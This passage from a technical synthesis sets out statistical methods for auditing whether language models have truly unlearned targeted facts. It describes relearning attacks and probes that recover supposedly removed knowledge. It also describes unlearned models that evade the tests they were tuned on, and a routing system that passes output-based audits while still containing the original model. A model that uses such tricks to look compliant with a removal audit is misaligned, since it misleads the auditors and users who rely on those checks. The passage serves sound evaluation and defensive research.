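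The test needs the damaged model because a broken model can look like one that has forgotten. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing features linked to cybersecurity lowered a model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 26.8 per cent, close to chance. Using Gaussian noise instead, as a control, lowered it to 32.4 per cent. Both altered models gave empty responses to about nine in ten prompts.

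Another way to check for damage is to test facts that no model learned. Kaleem included 48 people whose birth cities were never in the training data. After NPO, the log probability of the correct city fell by 10 to 17 even for these people. It fell by a further 8 to 32 for people whose birth cities were targeted for unlearning, and only this further drop is specific to the targeted facts.

### Checking the tests before the model

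Every test should first give the right result on the comparison models. In *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), one common test failed this check. It compares a model's loss on deleted texts with its loss on texts it never trained on, and a score of 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable. A Qwen model retrained without the deleted book passages should have scored about 0.5 but scored 0.257. The unseen passages came from a different set of books, so the test was partly detecting the difference between the books. When the unseen passages came from the same pool as the deleted ones, the score was 0.523.

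Gulati and Wunder also measured how much the loss on the deleted texts changes without any deletion. Repeating the original training with different randomness made almost no difference. A routine update on 200 new texts moved the loss 6 to 13 per cent as far as retraining without the deleted texts did. A residue score of 0.9 could therefore come from a routine update alone.

Testing the original model can reveal mistakes in the test itself. Kaleem's early code padded short prompts incorrectly, so GPT-2 processed words at the wrong positions. As a result, the original model appeared to contain only 38 per cent of the facts that were to be removed later, when it contained all of them.

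A test also needs a large enough gap between the scores of the original and the retain-only model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues refitted only the last layer of image classifiers on all the digits, including the forgotten 3. The original then recognised 97.5 per cent of the 3s, but models that had never trained on a 3 before the refitting recognised 94 to 96 per cent. Even a score of 97 per cent from an unlearned model is therefore very weak evidence that the test recovered forgotten knowledge.

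### Running the tests

The evaluator now runs the same tests on every model: direct questions, other questions, readouts, patching and retraining. Each retraining run starts from a fresh copy of the model. At least one of these tests must be one that the developer did not use to train the model or choose its settings. When Song and colleagues trained a model to lower its J-Access score, the score fell but more facts returned after retraining.

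A test can also mislead when it is used only to choose between finished models. Yang and Yeung judged 820 unlearned models by how closely they matched the retain-only model on the wordings used in training. In the models that looked adequate, new wordings still made the forgotten answers about 17 times as probable as expected for facts never learned (a log probability 2.82 higher).

The probability of the right answer can also be too low. All of Kaleem's unlearned models gave the forgotten cities a much lower probability than the retain-only model did. Kaleem describes this as the effect that Yang and Yeung found, but Yang and Yeung's effect has the opposite sign. The low probability also doesn't prove that the models could still tell the right city from the wrong ones. They picked the right city about as often as chance or more often, so unlearning had probably made all the cities less likely.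 Someone could then work out which people a model had been made to forget, but not where they were born.

Relearning is easiest to interpret when models start from the same level, because a gain of 20 points from a low start is hard to compare with the same gain from a higher one. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saved models throughout unlearning and compared those with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set. Kaleem took the first saved model that met three limits: at most 15 per cent correct on the forget set, at least 80 per cent of the original's accuracy on the retain set, and at most a 20 per cent rise in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text). Gradient difference never met all three on either model, which is worth reporting.

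A single model has to meet every limit. Gulati and Wunder found a setting where the average of three runs met the limits for both forgetting and general ability, but only one of the three models met both. None of the methods they tested produced a model that met every limit.

### Patterns and verdicts

The table below is also part of the synthesis. "Near 0" refers to the residue score and means within a margin chosen in advance.

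| Verdict | Direct questions | Indirect tests | Kept and new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access loss | Near 0 | At least one close to the withholding model's score, with full details | Normal |
| Partial storage loss | Near 0 | Above 0 but below the withholding model on every test, with the same facts missing each time | Normal |
| Removal as far as tested | Near 0 | Near 0 on every test | Normal |
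| General damage | Near 0 | Similar to the damaged model | Poor memory of kept facts, slow learning of new ones |
| Evasion of a test | Near 0 or well below | Near 0 on tests used in training or tuning, clearly above 0 on another | Usually normal |

General damage should be ruled out first, since it can produce a low score on any test. Access loss and partial storage loss are the hardest to separate, because a residue score of 0.5 could mean that half the facts are intact or that all of them are weaker. Comparing the test results fact by fact helps. If two tests each recover half of the facts independently, both will recover the same fact in about a quarter of cases. If that overlap is close to half, the same facts are surviving. The same tests should be run on the withholding model, because some facts may be easier to recover than others.

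A model can also fit more than one row. For example, it may have lost some facts completely and only the route to others.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has made a model forget the 200 facts in set A. The figures here are invented. The patching row uses the Unlearning Depth Score, where 0 means intact and 1 means erased. The relearning row gives the number of training steps needed to reach a target.

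| Test | Original | Retain-only | Withholding | Damaged | Unlearned | Residue score of the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Other questions | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Readout | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Patching | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Relearning | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 45 | 0.55 |
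| Direct questions about kept facts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.87 | – |

For other questions, the residue score is (0.48 − 0.32) / (0.80 − 0.32), or 0.33. The gap of 0.16 could be partly luck, so the evaluator calculates its standard error from the two scores and the 200 questions put to each model:

standard error = √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The 95 per cent interval is 0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.048, or about 0.07 to 0.25. It excludes zero, so the unlearned model contains more of the tested knowledge than the retain-only model. But the interval is wide enough that, even if the other two scores were exact, the residue score could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.48.

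General damage can't explain these results, because the unlearned model still answers 87 per cent of the questions about kept facts, while the damaged model answers only 33 per cent. The unlearned model has certainly lost access to some facts it still stores, since the readout, patching and relearning all recover much more than the direct questions do. It has probably lost some of the stored knowledge too, since it scores lower than the withholding model on every indirect test.

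At most, this model meets the first claim of removal. It fails the second because other questions recover some of the facts, so it would be unsafe even behind a company's interface. The evaluator would repeat all these steps for set B before reporting a result.

### Showing that little or nothing is left

The direct score differs from the retain-only model's by 0.01, but this doesn't show that the two are equal, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.10. On a test with only ten questions, a model that got six right would not differ significantly from a retain-only model that got three right.

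To support a claim of absence, the evaluator sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests, checks separately that the true difference is below the margin and above its negative. At the 5 per cent level, both tests pass if the 90 per cent interval lies entirely between those limits. Suppose the margin is 0.06, a tenth of the difference between the original and the retain-only model. The 90 per cent interval is −0.07 to 0.09, so the example doesn't establish even the first claim. If the observed difference stayed at 0.01, the evaluator would need about 460 questions for the interval to fit within the margin.

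Yang and Yeung based their margins on the differences between retain-only models trained in separate runs. The median margin was 0.93 in log probability. Of 322 unlearned models that had passed a test for remaining knowledge, only 28 per cent were equivalent, within the margin, to models that had never learned the facts.

Margins based on noise make removal easier to claim for noisier models. The Qwen models had a margin of 2.92, which allows an answer to be about 18 times too probable, and they made up 29 of the 38 models that met Yang and Yeung's final standard. Only four models passed when the smallest margin was applied to every model. An evaluator should therefore also set a maximum margin, based on how much remaining knowledge would be harmful.

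When a readout finds no knowledge, the tester also has to show that the readout works. To support the conclusion that RMU had removed the knowledge, Dingeto used two one-sided tests to show that the readout's score was within a small margin of its score on unknown questions. The same readout scored 0.751 on a positive control, which showed that it worked.

Running many tests increases the risk of a false positive. Five independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). Holm's correction compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With five tests, the strictest threshold is 0.01, which the result for other questions (p ≈ 0.001) would meet.

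The correction reduces false findings of remaining knowledge, but it also makes real remaining knowledge easier to miss. A claim of removal doesn't need the correction if it requires equivalence on every test, because extra tests then only make the claim harder to establish.

With very few facts, a corrected test may be unable to find anything. Yang and Yeung used a test that ranks the forgotten facts among facts never learned. With m of the first and n of the second, the smallest possible p-value is:

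1 / C(m + n, m)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/C(m + n, m), where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m facts from m + n. With four of each, that is 1/70, or 0.014. Comparing 20 unlearned models requires a p-value threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so the test could not have rejected any model, however much it remembered. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the smallest p-value was 1/4,845, or about 0.0002, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models. The extra facts take little work to add because no model has to learn or forget them.

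Sometimes a test recovers nothing at all. If the true recovery rate is p, the chance of no recoveries in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a method recovers none of 200 facts, its true recovery rate could therefore still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. This limit applies only to that method, and a better prompt might recover far more.

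The attempts must also be independent. Yang and Yeung's selection method never chose a suppressed model in 45 cases, which gives an upper limit of 6.4 per cent on how often it would do so. But those cases came from only nine architectures, and if cases from the same architecture tend to go the same way, the limit rises to 28.3 per cent. In TOFU, 200 questions cover only ten authors. If the facts about an author survive or disappear together, facts about up to 26 per cent of authors could be recoverable even when every attempt fails.

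### One model against a few training runs

Asking more questions reduces only one kind of uncertainty, because retain-only models trained from different random starting points also differ from one another. Evaluators can rarely train more than a few of these models. In one test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, they recognised between 47 and 71 per cent of the forgotten digits.

Neuropsychologists have the same difficulty when they compare one patient with a small control group. Crawford and Howell published a suitable method in 1998, which Crawford and Garthwaite later developed. It is a modified t-test that treats the patient as a sample of one:

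t = (patient's score − control average) / (s × √((n + 1)/n))

Here s is the standard deviation of the control group and n is its size. The test compares the result with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. An ordinary z-score divides by s alone and treats it as exact. With fewer than 50 controls, this overstates how abnormal someone is, according to *A taste for words and sounds*, which uses the method on a person who tastes words. Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, recommend the method for rare diseases, where large groups of patients are hard to find.

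Suppose five retain-only models in the invented example score 0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36 on other questions. Their average is 0.32 and their standard deviation, s, is 0.032. The unlearned model's score of 0.48 gives t = 0.16 / (0.032 × √1.2), or about 4.6, and a p-value of about 0.01. The z-score would be about 5, with a p-value below one in a million.

With fewer retain-only models, the unlearned model has to differ more from their average for the result to be significant. At the 5 per cent level, the required difference is 15.6 standard deviations with two retain-only models, 5.0 with three, 3.0 with five and 2.4 with ten. With two or three, an unlearned model can still contain a great deal of the target knowledge without differing significantly. Gulati and Wunder therefore say that their three training runs can't establish statistical equivalence.

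The same test works for a dissociation. The evaluator subtracts each retain-only model's direct score from its readout score, then checks whether the unlearned model's difference is unusually large compared with theirs. Kannan and Tree compared each person with younger controls, older controls and both together, and reached the same classification each time. An evaluator could also check whether the verdict changes with a different group of retain-only models.

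All this concerns a single unlearned model. To judge an unlearning method, the evaluator also has to repeat the unlearning several times.

### Testing without a retain-only model

An evaluator who has no retain-only model can compare the forgotten facts with facts the model never learned. Yang and Yeung measured how much each answer's log probability had changed from the base model, which had learned neither kind of fact. They rejected the model if the log probabilities of the forgotten answers had risen significantly more than those of comparable never-learned answers. In a final check with held-out wordings, the test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retain-only model in 44.

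This works only if the forgotten facts can't be inferred from the retained data. On TOFU, the test rejected every unlearned model, because even the retain-only model assigned much higher probability to the forgotten answers than to new ones. Yang and Yeung prove that the problem is general. Suppose two situations look identical to the evaluator, but the retained data imply the fact in only one of them. A retain-only model would then encode the fact in one case and not in the other, so no rule based on what the evaluator can see is right in both.

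An evaluator can at least check which situation is likely. Yang and Yeung gave the base model the supporting evidence for a fact in its prompt and measured how well it predicted the answer. In a controlled experiment, the gap between this score and the original model's score closely tracked the true gap between the retain-only and original models, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Evaluators can still use patching to rank unlearned models, as Lee and colleagues found. But the third and fourth claims need a baseline for ignorance. Without a retain-only model, an evaluator can refute these claims by finding clear evidence of knowledge, but can establish them only if the never-learned facts are a fair substitute.

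### Testing without the weights

An outsider who can only send prompts can test the first claim and try to refute the second. If the interface also gives token probabilities, the outsider can use them to compare true answers with decoys. The outsider can't test the third claim, because readouts and patching require access to the hidden states. The outsider can test the fourth only if the company lets customers train the model further and the outsider can compare the forgotten facts with new ones.

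Yang and Yeung show how much remaining knowledge an outsider could miss. They took the original model, with its knowledge intact, and subtracted 10 from its score for each token of the forgotten answers. The altered model passed all their output-based tests in 12 of 45 cases. They also built a system that sent any question naming a forgotten subject to the base model and everything else to the original. This system passed their test for remaining knowledge in 10 cases, although it still contained the unchanged original model.
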